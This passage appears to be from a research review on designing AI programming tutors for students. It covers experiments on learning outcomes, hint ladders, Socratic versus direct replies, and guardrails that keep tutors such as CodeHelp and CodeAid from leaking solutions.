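Sankaranarayanan then switched the AI off for everyone and introduced a bug. When a user added a course, it appeared on the screen without waiting for the database to confirm it, then vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the code, which had worked before for the AI groups. Of those who had worked by hand, 18 of 26 (69%) succeeded, compared with 6 of 26 (23%) who had used unrestricted AI and 16 of 26 (62%) who had explained their code.

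Before losing access to the AI, the two Cursor groups built applications that passed 92% and 89% of the automatic checks, compared with 65% for the group working by hand. A teacher who marked only the finished applications could not have told which Cursor group was able to repair its own.

Some of this result may have other causes. The locked button raised the average building time from 48 minutes to 65, so the students may have gained from the delay as well as from explaining. Sankaranarayanan concedes that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The group that worked by hand met fewer of the requirements, so their programs were probably shorter and easier to search. The fault was in code the students already had, so the experiment tested whether they understood their own program and provides no evidence about the next one. Even so, this test is more useful than a quiz for courses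 where students build things with AI, because someone will have to repair what they build.

The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the fault had behaved much like the successful programmers in Shen and Tamkin's table. They had sent an average of 4.2 prompts asking for explanations, compared with 0.4 for those who failed.

Other experiments with programming students found that AI neither improved nor harmed learning. In an experiment summarised by Mayr, Bassner and colleagues (2026) had computer science students solve a programming task without AI, with a general-purpose model, or with Iris, a tutor that gives advice but does not reveal the solution. Both AI groups scored better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but neither learned more or understood code better than the group without AI.

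Iris withheld what most published guidelines recommend withholding, and that alone did not improve learning. A rule against complete solutions keeps the code out of the reply, but the assistant can still tell the student where the fault is, why it occurs and what kind of test would fix it. In a unit on indices, that would be nearly everything on the designer's list of work for the learner.

The earlier results that Mayr reviews are also mixed. In 2023 Kazemitabaar's group found that novices with a code generator finished more tasks and did no worse than other novices when they later worked without it. In 2024 Jošt and colleagues reported lower final grades among students who relied more on language models to write and debug code, and Kosar and colleagues found no clear difference between students with and without ChatGPT. Weak students may already rely more on AI, so a link between reliance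 and low grades is not by itself evidence of harm.

### Results from other subjects

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with no AI, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. One version gave away answers like an ordinary chatbot, and the other only helped students find them. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems.

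Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite for unrestricted AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on the screen. The others could use Wikipedia, the library and the open web, but not AI. Everyone took a short test without help immediately afterwards, then took a second test and wrote a second essay a week later.

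Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). Graders also rated their second essay, written without AI, 0.24 SD higher. These modest gains are evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn something they still know a week later.

The chat logs help explain this result. Most AI users (61%) worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. The 9% who mostly had it write for them submitted better essays that day, but their unaided essays a week later showed no such advantage. That group must be fewer than ten people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Students with access also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. When the aim is to learn about carbon capture, the assistant can draft sentences with little loss, and students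 can spend the time saved on reading.

A designer can also reserve the wrong step for the learner. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam with either a textbook or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it only after reading on their own for a while scored 0.21 SD lower than those who could use it from the start. Requiring students to struggle alone first may suit some kinds of work and not others, so a designer who requires it should have a particular skill in mind.

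### The Maryland trial

The largest of these experiments involved 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025, in subjects from English to biology. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add an assistant to their course website. It drew on materials the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

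In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (P < 0.10). Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests to the assistant, and asked for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%.

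Bartanen (2026), a professor of education, thinks many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* points out that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term. With so little use, the assistant should have had little effect.

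The size of the loss supports the objection. If the whole 0.37 SD had come from the 15% of students who opened the assistant, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average. That would take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class, in many cases after one conversation. Any real effect must therefore have reached students some other way, for instance because instructors who had the assistant ran their courses differently. The loss could also be due to chance, since with only 15 instructors on each side, a few who marked strictly or set little work online could shift the average.

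Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) that the study had produced no clear findings. The university has postponed the campus-wide launch. The trial does little to show that AI tutoring lowers grades, but it is good evidence that students may ignore an assistant their university built, especially when they could use ChatGPT instead.

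Liu found higher take-up in a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice website for middle schools (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Teachers chose the problems, and the AI tutor helped with the steps. Half of the 6,000 pupils did at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who did less. The gain can't be attributed to Goblins, because keener pupils may have practised more.

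### Why the results differ

How people use the assistant probably explains a good deal of how well they do afterwards. People who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for finished work in Shen and Tamkin's study, in Sankaranarayanan's and, more tentatively, in Contractor and Reyes's. A study's average result therefore depends on how many of each kind of user it includes. In Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group, 15 students pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. These people chose how to work, so their habits may reflect ability or interest. Sankaranarayanan's locked button is better evidence because it imposed the explaining on randomly chosen people.

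Time matters too, because an assistant that finishes the task sooner also shortens the practice. Bergh and Vassar's students spent 16 minutes on the tasks with ChatGPT and 24 without. Sankaranarayanan's participants spent 48 minutes building with unrestricted AI and 88 by hand. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups spent about the same time studying, and the AI group learned more. This fits the idea that AI does less damage, or even helps, when the time it saves is spent studying. But time can't be the whole explanation, since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about as long with AI as without it and still learned less.

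The kind of learning may matter even more, although none of these experiments tested that directly. Contractor and Reyes tested what students knew about a subject, and a clear explanation can supply much of that. Finding a fault in a program is a skill, which people build largely through practice. This may be why a chatbot that can explain gene editing well is less help to someone who needs to learn why `bar` returns 24 at the top edge. This difference is also a reason to list skills and facts separately when deciding what students must do alone.

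Comparison groups also differ from study to study. Bergh and Vassar's had Google without its AI features, Sankaranarayanan's had only official documentation, and Fischer and colleagues' had a textbook. Contractor and Reyes note that other researchers compare AI with taught classes or human tutoring, which is a much more demanding comparison. In Maryland, students without the university's assistant could still use any commercial chatbot, so a result of "no difference" there could mean that AI has no effect or that both groups were using it.

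Finally, every model in these experiments dates from early 2025 or before. Bastani's students had GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Contractor and Reyes's students had GPT-4o, and Sankaranarayanan's novices had Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models write better code and probably explain it better, so they could widen the gap between people who ask for explanations and people who ask for solutions. They also make fewer errors, which leaves students fewer to find and fix. Maier and colleagues found that programmers' productivity gains did not grow between 2022 and 2025 as models improved, but they had too few studies to tell whether the effects on learning changed.

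Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be larger with coding agents than with chat, because a person who delegates a whole task no longer has to work out what to ask. Most of the students Pinto and colleagues surveyed could not explain their agents' code, which fits that expectation. An agent can repair `bar` without the student doing any step in the table. A course that permits agents therefore has to explicitly assign some of those steps to the student, for example by asking them to predict the corner values in writing before the agent starts and to do a repair by hand afterwards.

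## Choosing how much help to give

A course can reserve the boundary test in `bar` for the student, but the student will eventually get stuck on it and ask for help. The assistant then has to write something useful about a step it is supposed to leave to the student.

Many designers use a hint ladder, a fixed sequence of help from a nudge to the full solution, which the assistant releases one step at a time. Xiao, Hou and Stamper built a four-step ladder for Python beginners, described in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024). The student first learns where to look, then reads in a sentence or two what to do next, then sees code for a similar problem, and finally gets the exact code for the next step. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes an eight-step ladder for two university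 data structures courses. It begins with encouragement that contains no new information and ends with a complete program, which students can see only if the instructor has switched that step on.

### A ladder for `bar`

A six-step ladder is enough for `bar`. The one below covers the silent fault at the top edge, for a unit on lists and indices where the student should work out the boundary test alone.

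| Step | What the assistant could write | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a prediction | "On a grid of ones, what should `bar(values, 0, 5)` return? Work it out, then run it." | Count the cells that exist, notice that 24 is not 14, and find the cause |
| 2. Point to the failing input | "`bar(values, 0, 5)` returns 24, but it should return 14." | Find out where the ten extra cells come from |
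| 3. Name the concept | "Python counts negative indices from the end of a list, so `values[-2]` is row 8." | See that columns have the same problem, and decide how to keep the loop on the grid |
| 4. Give pseudocode | "For each cell in the block, add its value if the cell is on the grid and is not the centre." | Turn "on the grid" into a test that covers both ends |
| 5. Give partial code | `if ___ <= i < ___ and ___ <= j < ___ and (i, j) != (row, col):` | Fill in four numbers |
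| 6. Give the solution with an explanation | The finished line, with the reason for each half of the test | Follow the explanation and check the corner cells |

Some steps give away more than others. Between steps 1 and 2, the student loses the chance to work out the right answer independently of the program, which is how programmers find silent faults. Step 3 gives a fact that the student could discover by printing `i` and looking at row −2 but would be unlikely to guess. The student loses the most at step 5, because the shape of the line shows that the test needs a lower bound, and the student can fill the blanks with 0 and 10 without knowing what the 0 is for.

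Partial code can also lead a student away from a good plan of their own. A student who planned to shorten the loop with `range(max(0, row - 2), min(10, row + 3))`, and to do the same for the columns, had a correct repair but can't continue with it in the template. An assistant that can see the student's code should write step 5 to fit that code.

### Two faults need two ladders

Most students will start from the crash at cell (8, 5), because that is the fault Python reports. The assistant could take a student through all six steps for that crash. The student would predict which rows the loop visits, be told that the last row is row 9, read pseudocode for skipping rows past the end, and finally receive `i < 10 and j < 10`. Every hint would be correct and the crashes would stop, but the program would still produce the wrong sums.

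Even the pseudocode in step 4 doesn't prevent this. A student who has only seen the crash will probably read "on the grid" as "not past row 9". Nothing on the screen then prompts them to ask again, so an assistant that waits for questions will never reach the second ladder.

A well-chosen test input solves much of the problem. Cell (0, 9), the top right corner, crashes at first because column 10 does not exist. Once the student adds the two upper limits, the same call on a grid of ones returns 14, although the cell has only eight neighbours. If the assistant asks the student to predict the result before each run, the student sees both faults in turn, without being told about them first. The review *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) gives designers another reason to supply such inputs. It describes research in which language models wrote better hints when their instructions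 included failing test cases.

### What students do with the steps

General hints often aren't enough for beginners to proceed. Xiao and colleagues watched 12 students who were new to programming think aloud while solving data-analysis exercises. Each time students requested help, they could open a series of hints one at a time. Among the hints that experts had judged appropriate, students most often made the right change after seeing example code for a similar problem (35 cases, or 59%). In five more cases, they needed the exact code.

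One student had forgotten how to write a `for` loop. She already knew she needed one, which was all the hint in words covered, so she went straight on to the example, corrected her punctuation and stopped there. Another guiding question would have wasted her time, because the exercise was about data and she had only forgotten the syntax. Another student added a new error by copying a line from an example without reading the comment beside it, which explained that the line was written for a different column order. The study had 12 participants and used a model from 2024, so it is more useful for examples than for estimating how often these things happen.

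More detailed help is not always more useful. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) randomised the feedback that students in an online web-development course got on each exercise. One version listed up to three problems in the code, with explanations and next steps. A second did the same for a single problem. A third named up to three problems but gave no next steps. A comparison group got only the usual error messages.

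All three versions of the feedback shortened the time from a student's first submission to a correct one. The fullest version saved about 11%, the single-problem version 19%, and the one without next steps 18%. Students therefore lost no time when the feedback named a problem and left the repair to them, at least on exercises that they solved within half an hour. Novices, however, needed almost as many attempts with single-problem feedback as with none, probably because they fixed one problem, resubmitted and then had to fix the next. These results show that giving less help can be efficient, but because they measure performance, they don't establish whether students learned more from it.

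### Socratic and direct replies

A designer must also choose how the assistant phrases its help. A Socratic assistant replies with guiding questions, while a direct one explains briefly but may still withhold the solution. For example, "Which row does Python read when `i` is −2?" and "Python reads row −2 as row 8" are on the same step of the ladder. The student can answer the question by running one line of code.

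Eastwood and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their University of Florida experiment that used `bar`, randomly assigning students to one of four assistants. Two were Socratic, instructed to guide students only through questions, and two were direct. Within each style, one assistant received the problem statement and the student's current code, and the other received only the chat. None was supposed to give complete solutions.

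| | Direct, sees the code | Direct, chat only | Socratic, sees the code | Socratic, chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.16 | 3.53 | 4.12 |
| Messages per problem | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Characters per message | 81 | 126 | 54 | 69 |
| Full comprehension of the repair | 67% | 61% | 48% | 50% |

The differences in the first rating, the number of messages and their length are statistically significant. Students whose Socratic assistant could see their code gave it clearly the lowest rating for help with the tasks. Those whose Socratic assistant could not see their code sent about twice as many messages as any other group, because they had to describe the problem and answer questions about it.

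Access to the code saved students typing but made the Socratic assistant less popular. Perhaps students find questions more irritating when the assistant clearly has what it needs to answer. Seven of the 30 students (23%) who had the Socratic assistant with code access used an outside chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though this difference could easily be chance. Most students who used an outside chatbot complained of inadequate guidance, and four complained of going in circles. One called the assistant "super rigid".

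The comprehension figures favour the direct assistants, but they are weak evidence too. With about 30 students in a group, chance could produce a gap of more than 20 points, and the difference between 48% and 67% is not statistically significant. Students also explained the repair straight after the exercise, so the figures don't show what they remembered later. The analysis includes only 132 of the 254 students who signed up. Some of the others never used the chatbot or did not finish, and an annoying assistant could have contributed to that.

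The trial also can't fully separate the style of help from the amount. A direct reply usually contains more information than a question, so students with the direct assistants probably got help a step or so higher on the ladder most of the time.

#### Slower work, and sometimes more learning

Socratic help did not speed students up in other experiments either. In *To Tell or to Ask?*, Liding, Osmolovskiy and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 178 students in an introductory course either targeted or Socratic hints over two semesters. Students with Socratic hints spent more time, made more attempts, typed more and repeated more of their errors. The repeated errors suggest that the questions often didn't tell students what was wrong. The researchers found no sign that these students did better in the long run.

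*Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a graded lab at IIT Kanpur in India, where students wrote C programs with pointers. On one question, 23 students who asked for help received ordinary AI hints, and another 23 received Socratic ones. An ordinary hint told a student that a function was missing and what it should loop through, while a Socratic hint asked which data structure could keep track of a traveller's position. The two groups completed the question at about the same rate (83% and 78%).

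Students rated the ordinary hints slightly more helpful, while experts who read the same hints preferred the Socratic ones. Neither judgement measures learning, and the lab did not include a later test. The disagreement matters mostly for designers who plan to rely on only one group's ratings.

In *Pacing for Mastery*, Tran, Gao and colleagues (2026) offered students in introductory courses a fast, a medium or a slow assistant, and did find a benefit. The slow one, which was also Socratic, significantly increased learning, especially among students with less prior knowledge. The fast one at first helped students who were more advanced, but they forgot enough to cancel the gain. The medium one, set up with the kind of instructions teachers typically write, did not significantly improve learning. The slow assistant's benefit may have come from its questions or from the extra time.

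A similar delay appears in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), which compared a tutor that led programming students through a reflective dialogue with one that helped them improve their prompts. The dialogue group did worse on the first tasks but gained significantly more between the tests given before and after the lab sessions. However, it started well behind the other group, and groups that start low often catch up a little anyway.

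Tran's result for students with less prior knowledge is the most interesting of these because it conflicts with the idea that weaker students need direct answers. It doesn't show that a Socratic assistant suits every beginner, because a question only helps if the student has some way to find the answer.

#### Questions with something to run

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a report by a team at Tsinghua University in China on its own learning platform, describes a preregistered experiment in which students practised competitive programming with one of three assistants that ran on the same model. The first was an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot. The second was a chat tutor told to act as a teacher and withhold complete solutions. The third, AI Cosmos, also withheld them but added a workspace where students could write, run and debug code. A week later, all the students took a test with two new problems.

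The chat tutor's students scored lowest, averaging 49.8 points out of 100, compared with 61.5 for the ordinary chatbot's students and 68.0 for AI Cosmos students. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.20), and only 54 of the 140 recruits finished, between 17 and 19 per group. As a stricter measure, two experts who did not know which tool each student had used judged whether each program implemented the intended algorithm. AI Cosmos students did this on an average of 1.11 of the two problems, significantly more than the chat tutor's students, who averaged 0.50. The ordinary chatbot's students averaged 0.76.

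The highest and lowest groups both had an assistant that withheld complete solutions, so withholding cannot explain the gap between them. The team credits the workspace, which is plausible, but its platform also organised the conversation differently, and the team was testing its own product. If the team is right, steps 1 and 2 for `bar` need a place to run the function, because a student who can print `i` has much more information than one who can only talk about cell (0, 5).

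Teachers who design their own assistants choose different styles. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 19 classes used Socratic coaches that guided students without giving away the answer, including a debugging partner for Python labs. Another 25 classes used assistants that explained concepts and answered questions about the course. The improvement in the title therefore can't be credited to Socratic coaching alone.

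### The dispute over withholding

The argument for holding back solutions starts from productive struggle, the idea that working on a problem you cannot yet solve builds knowledge that being given the answer does not. Soderstrom and Bjork's review of practice conditions supports this idea in general. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI tutors. It recommends that designers build in friction and have the assistant withhold answers on purpose, then withdraw its support as students improve. It is a position paper that draws on earlier teaching research and reports no experiment.

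Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues argue in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* that complete solutions can limit incidental learning, what people pick up as a by-product of doing a task. For example, a student who prints `i` to find the ten extra cells may discover negative indices, and may also learn that printing a loop variable is a good way to find a fault.

Hint abuse is also a practical reason not to release more help at every request. Older tutoring programs often gave a sequence of hints ending in the answer, and some students clicked through the earlier hints without reading them. Researchers call this gaming the system. Pisan cites evidence that students who extract answers this way learn substantially less than those who reason. The students who click most may have understood least to begin with, so the clicking may not be the whole cause. Still, a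 ladder that releases a step for every request gives the solution after six requests, and a button that reveals the solution gives it after one.

Students can game questions too. Woollaston and colleagues warn that students learn to type superficial answers to get past automated prompts to reflect. At step 1 of the ladder for `bar`, a student can enter any number as a prediction and go on to step 2.

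Students may not learn more even when they stop asking for finished work. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2026) describes an intervention that moved pupils towards more productive habits and reduced "executive" queries, in which pupils ask the chatbot to do the work for them. Exam grades did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that better habits with the tool may not make up for gaps in basic knowledge.

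#### What worked examples can do

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples with students who solved the equations themselves. The first group needed less time and later solved similar equations faster and with fewer mistakes. The usual explanation is that beginners searching for a solution spend most of their attention on the search and have little left for noticing why the right steps work.

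Sweller and Cooper found this advantage only for problems with the same structure as the examples. It also shrinks as people learn, and full guidance can become less effective than lighter help for those who already know the material. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, and Mihaylova and colleagues took it into account when they designed their feedback without next steps.

For `bar`, a worked example could be the same task in one dimension:

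```python
def near(items, k):
    total = 0
    for i in range(k - 2, k + 3):
        if 0 <= i < len(items) and i != k:
            total += items[i]
    return total
```

This example, with a sentence on why the test needs `0 <= i`, teaches the whole idea. The student still has to recognise the same fault in a grid, see that it affects columns as well as rows, and change the code. The example gives away more than step 3 because the student sees the form of the test. Someone who has never met negative indices probably loses little by seeing it, but a student who has already repaired two similar functions would lose the practice.

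Much of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of full solution as one. Students in worked-example research study a solution to one problem and later solve others, whereas students who abuse hints submit the solution to the assigned problem and have no second problem to solve. A designer can accept both findings by giving beginners complete solutions to other problems, with practice straight afterwards, while withholding the solution to the exercise itself.

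That compromise rests on an inference, because Sweller and Cooper's students had no chatbot to ask or deadline to meet. Students can copy an example as easily as a solution, as the student in Xiao's study did with the wrong column. An assistant could also write an "example" that is just `bar` with new variable names, which would give students the solution.

### The English rule on worked examples

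The Department for Education's default is to withhold worked examples. The evidence on hint abuse supports this when the example solves the pupil's current exercise, since a pupil who only wants to finish will take the answer if it is there. The evidence gives much less reason to withhold a complete example of a different problem, which would not finish the exercise.

Worked-example research conflicts with that part of the rule, because school pupils are beginners in most of what they study and beginners benefit most from examples. The ministry's one sample exception, reviewing prior knowledge, adds to the conflict. Pupils who are reviewing already know some of the material, so expertise reversal implies that they need complete examples less than pupils meeting a topic for the first time.

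The ministry's wish that pupils make an attempt before seeing a solution is easier to defend, but it too suits some cases badly, such as when a pupil who has never met negative indices is working on the top edge of `bar`. Similarly, Fischer and colleagues found that students did worse when they had to read alone before using an AI tutor, though they studied reading for an exam, not programming.

The ministry also asks for progressive disclosure, and there is some evidence for it outside programming. Reddig (2026) compared an algebra tutor that showed every step of a problem from the start with two versions that revealed steps as needed. Both as-needed versions raised course grades, mainly because students completed more problems, so the gain may have come from extra practice.

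A ban on complete examples is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a product shows them, whereas deciding whether an example is too close to the homework takes judgement. The rule would still serve pupils better if it withheld solutions to assigned work by default and allowed complete examples of other problems while a topic is new, provided the pupil then has to solve a problem.

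### When to move up

A reasonable rule is that the assistant moves up one step when the student has acted on the last hint and is still stuck at the same point. Running the code, changing it or answering the question with a reason all count as acting, but asking again or waiting does not. This stops students from clicking through the hints, while a student who has tried the last hint can get the next step with one more message.

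Where the assistant starts depends on what information the student already has. For the crash, it can begin by asking which rows the list contains, because the error message already gives a hint. For the silent fault, it needs to start with step 1. For each new fault, the assistant returns to the bottom of the ladder, because a student who needed pseudocode for the crash may only need to be asked for a prediction about the top edge.

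The assistant can skip the ladder for facts and syntax that the exercise isn't meant to practise. If a student on an image processing course asks how to write a chained comparison, the assistant should just show one. It should also supply facts that the student has no way of finding out, because withholding them makes the student wait, without the struggle that justifies withholding help.

For a unit on indices, the assistant should stop at step 4 while the student is still working things out, and show the one-dimensional example before it goes on to partial code. If the student still needs step 6, the solution should come with a similar function to write without help, such as one that finds the largest value around a cell, so that the solution serves as a worked example.

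Parts of this rule have some support. Wood's block puzzle experiment supported adjusting the level of help up or down according to the child's last attempt. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics trial in which AI help after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to be right and reduced the number of attempts students needed to recover. On a delayed test, the gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material that students had practised. The rule as a whole is a judgement based on these findings, and a course that adopts it should check it with unassisted tests.

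Pisan adds a useful minimum level of help. When a student shows faulty code and asks for help, the tutor may describe the approach in words, even if its estimate of the student's skill would otherwise allow only a smaller hint. Exams and restrictions for misconduct override this. Pisan considers blocking an honest question worse than most errors, because students who are refused too often return to ordinary chatbots.

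### Signs that the help is too thin or too generous

Too little help usually shows up in the chat log. The student sends more messages, the messages get shorter, and the same error comes back after each reply. In the Florida trial, students whose assistant asked questions without seeing their code sent 11 messages per problem, compared with four or five in the other groups. In Liding's Socratic group, the sign was repeated errors. Help can also become inadequate late in a task. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reviews research in which AI hints became too vague as students neared the end of an assignment, when the remaining mistake was small and specific.

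Some students send the assistant no messages because they have moved to another chatbot. Teachers have reason to ask questions when a student's broken code suddenly becomes a perfect function with no messages in between, or when a class hardly uses the assistant.

Help that is too generous is harder to notice because everything appears to go well. One sign is long replies that list every fault at once. In the lab at IIT Kanpur, AI feedback averaged 129 words for each incorrect program, while teaching assistants working without AI wrote 13. Ahmed and colleagues found that these short notes, which pointed to the immediate next step and sometimes gave the answer away, were associated with fewer attempts. Length is only a rough sign, since a short reply can also give away the solution.

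The student's actions after the reply are more telling. Someone who asks for the next hint within seconds, without editing or running anything, is probably waiting for the solution. Someone whose new line exactly matches the hint may have copied it. Another warning sign is that a student cannot remember any of the code they just submitted, as happened with some students in Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group.

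Asking a student what would happen if somebody deleted `0 <= i` is one way to check whether they have understood the repair of `bar`. The function would run without an error but return wrong sums for the top two rows. A student who copied the line will probably answer that it would crash.

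## Making the assistant hold back solutions reliably

In a unit on indices, the assistant should stop at pseudocode while a student is still working on `bar`, but the underlying model can write the finished line and sometimes does. A reply that gives away the solution despite the guardrail is called a solution leak. Designers can instruct the model to withhold solutions, filter its replies with fixed rules, have a second model check them, or train the model to behave more like a tutor. Many course assistants combine these methods, but each can also block help the student needs.

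### Why an instruction is not enough

The simplest guardrail is a system prompt, standing instructions that the designer sends to the model with every student message. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-4o tutor in a cybersecurity course with 309 students. Its system prompt instructed it to avoid giving out answers and to help students think the problem through. The researchers classified the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations about straightforward exercises, where leaked solutions are easiest to spot. In 55 of them (14.5%), that reply gave the student the solution. They consider this a slight overestimate, since students tend to stop asking once they get a solution. The tutor also responded to similar questions with guidance in one conversation and a solution in another.

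An assistant told not to give solutions may still give one, partly by chance, because a language model builds a reply piece by piece, picking each piece from a range of likely continuations. The instruction only makes a solution less likely, and the student's request may make it more likely again. In *CodeHelp*, Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023) found that the GPT-3.5 models they used were "strongly biased towards providing a complete solution", even when the prompt told them not to.

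Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its documentation for Claude Code. An output style is a set of written instructions for how the agent should respond throughout a session, and one built-in style tells it to leave some of the coding to the user. Because a style is only an instruction, Anthropic writes, "nothing enforces it". For anything that has to happen every time, the company recommends a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point whatever the model writes. Course assistants similarly need both an instruction to shape ordinary replies and conventional software around the model to catch replies that don't follow it.

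### How CodeHelp processes a question

CodeHelp, the assistant that Denny's students used in Auckland, adds several such steps around the model. Liffiton and colleagues first tried it in a course with 52 students.

A student starts by filling in a form with separate boxes for the programming language, the code, the error message and the question. The boxes show students what a useful technical question contains and give the model the same information in the same order each time.

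CodeHelp then sends the request to the model twice, in parallel. One copy is for a sufficiency check, in which the model summarises the request and reasons about it before deciding whether critical information is missing. If a student pasted in the function `bar` and wrote "it doesn't work", the check might produce a question about what `bar` should return. Because the check can be wrong, the student also gets a normal reply, labelled as an attempt. Liffiton and colleagues wanted to keep students from getting stuck in a series of clarification requests.

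In *SocraticAI*, Sunil and Thakkar (2025) chose a stricter design that requires students to ask a well-formed question and limits daily use. They report that students moved from vague requests to breaking problems down within two or three weeks, although this may be partly because they knew more by then. The risk is that students who understand least find it hardest to ask such questions. In a survey about CodeHelp, 14 of 45 students mentioned difficulty using it, often because they didn't know what to ask.

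CodeHelp uses the other copy of the request to produce the main reply. It adds a sentence to the student's question asking for no example code, and repeats this instruction in the prompt. Teachers can also list words the reply should avoid, such as `sum` in a course where students should add up a list with a loop. Since the model doesn't always follow these instructions, CodeHelp generates two replies, scores each on whether it contains a block of code or a listed word, and keeps the better one.

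If the better reply still contains a block of code, another model rewrites the reply without it, because just deleting the code would leave sentences that refer to something the student cannot see. The cheap model that wrote the main replies could not do this rewriting reliably, so Liffiton and colleagues used a more expensive one, which succeeded in nearly all cases.

CodeHelp does not let students ask follow-up questions in the same conversation. The researchers set this limit because a model is more likely to go wrong as a conversation gets longer, but it also prevents CodeHelp from giving a student a series of increasingly specific hints.

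These steps remove code, but the solution can still get through. In one of the published examples, a student's function tries to delete a character from a word using a method that Python strings don't have. CodeHelp explains the error and then recommends `word.replace(character, '')`. This is the complete fix, but the filter misses it because it only detects code blocks and this code is inside a sentence. For `bar`, the rewriting model could turn the boundary test into "check that the row and column are both at least 0 and less than 10", which contains no code but leaves the student almost nothing to work out.

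A reply without code can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. Another student asked CodeHelp to write a loop that prints a word backwards. The reply gave no code but told the student to count from 11, the length of "Hello World", down to 0. The characters are in positions 0 to 10, so a loop that starts at 11 crashes with an index error, just as `bar` does at the bottom edge.

### How CodeAid hides the code it writes

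CodeAid, a C programming assistant built by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, takes the opposite approach by letting the model write the code but hiding it from the learner.

When a student asks how to do something, one model call writes a working program. A second call turns it into pseudocode and attaches an explanation to each line. The student sees the pseudocode but not the program, and can point at a line to see its explanation. While the model writes the hidden program, the screen shows how many lines it has written.

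Repairing a student's code takes five steps:

1. Software strips the comments from the student's code and tidies the layout.
2. A model writes a corrected version, which stays hidden.
3. Software matches each line of the corrected version to the original.
4. Software labels the student's own code to show which lines the correction changes, removes or adds.
5. A model explains each label.

The student gets back their own code with the faulty lines highlighted and explained. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that the model gave much better advice when it wrote the corrected code before listing suggestions.

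For a C version of `bar`, CodeAid would probably highlight the `if` line and explain that it must also test whether the cell exists. The student still writes the test but no longer has to find the line, which is a loss in a unit on debugging. The hidden repair may also be incomplete. If it contains only `i < 10 and j < 10`, the explanation will cover the crash but not the silent fault, and the student cannot run the hidden code to find out. The designer could have the assistant run the repair against the course's tests before showing any explanation.

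Hiding code by design worked better than asking the model not to write it. Among the sampled replies, the repair feature never displayed corrected code. The leaks came from the two features that answered questions in free text, which gave solutions of one to three lines in 37 cases, about 2% of the whole sample. Pseudocode can still reveal a lot. In the feature that helps students write code, 53% of the 77 sampled replies set out exactly the behaviour the student had asked for, which is equivalent to reaching step 4 of the ladder for `bar` on the first request.

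### What the methods cost

Fixed rules can stop almost all leaks if the designer accepts many wrong refusals. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) tested a filter on a model's replies to 599 mathematics tutoring requests. The filter compared each reply with the reference solution and replaced any that broke its rules with a stock reply. Without the filter, at least two of three AI judges flagged 181 replies as leaks. With the strictest filter, no reply was flagged by more than one judge, although 237 were still flagged by one.

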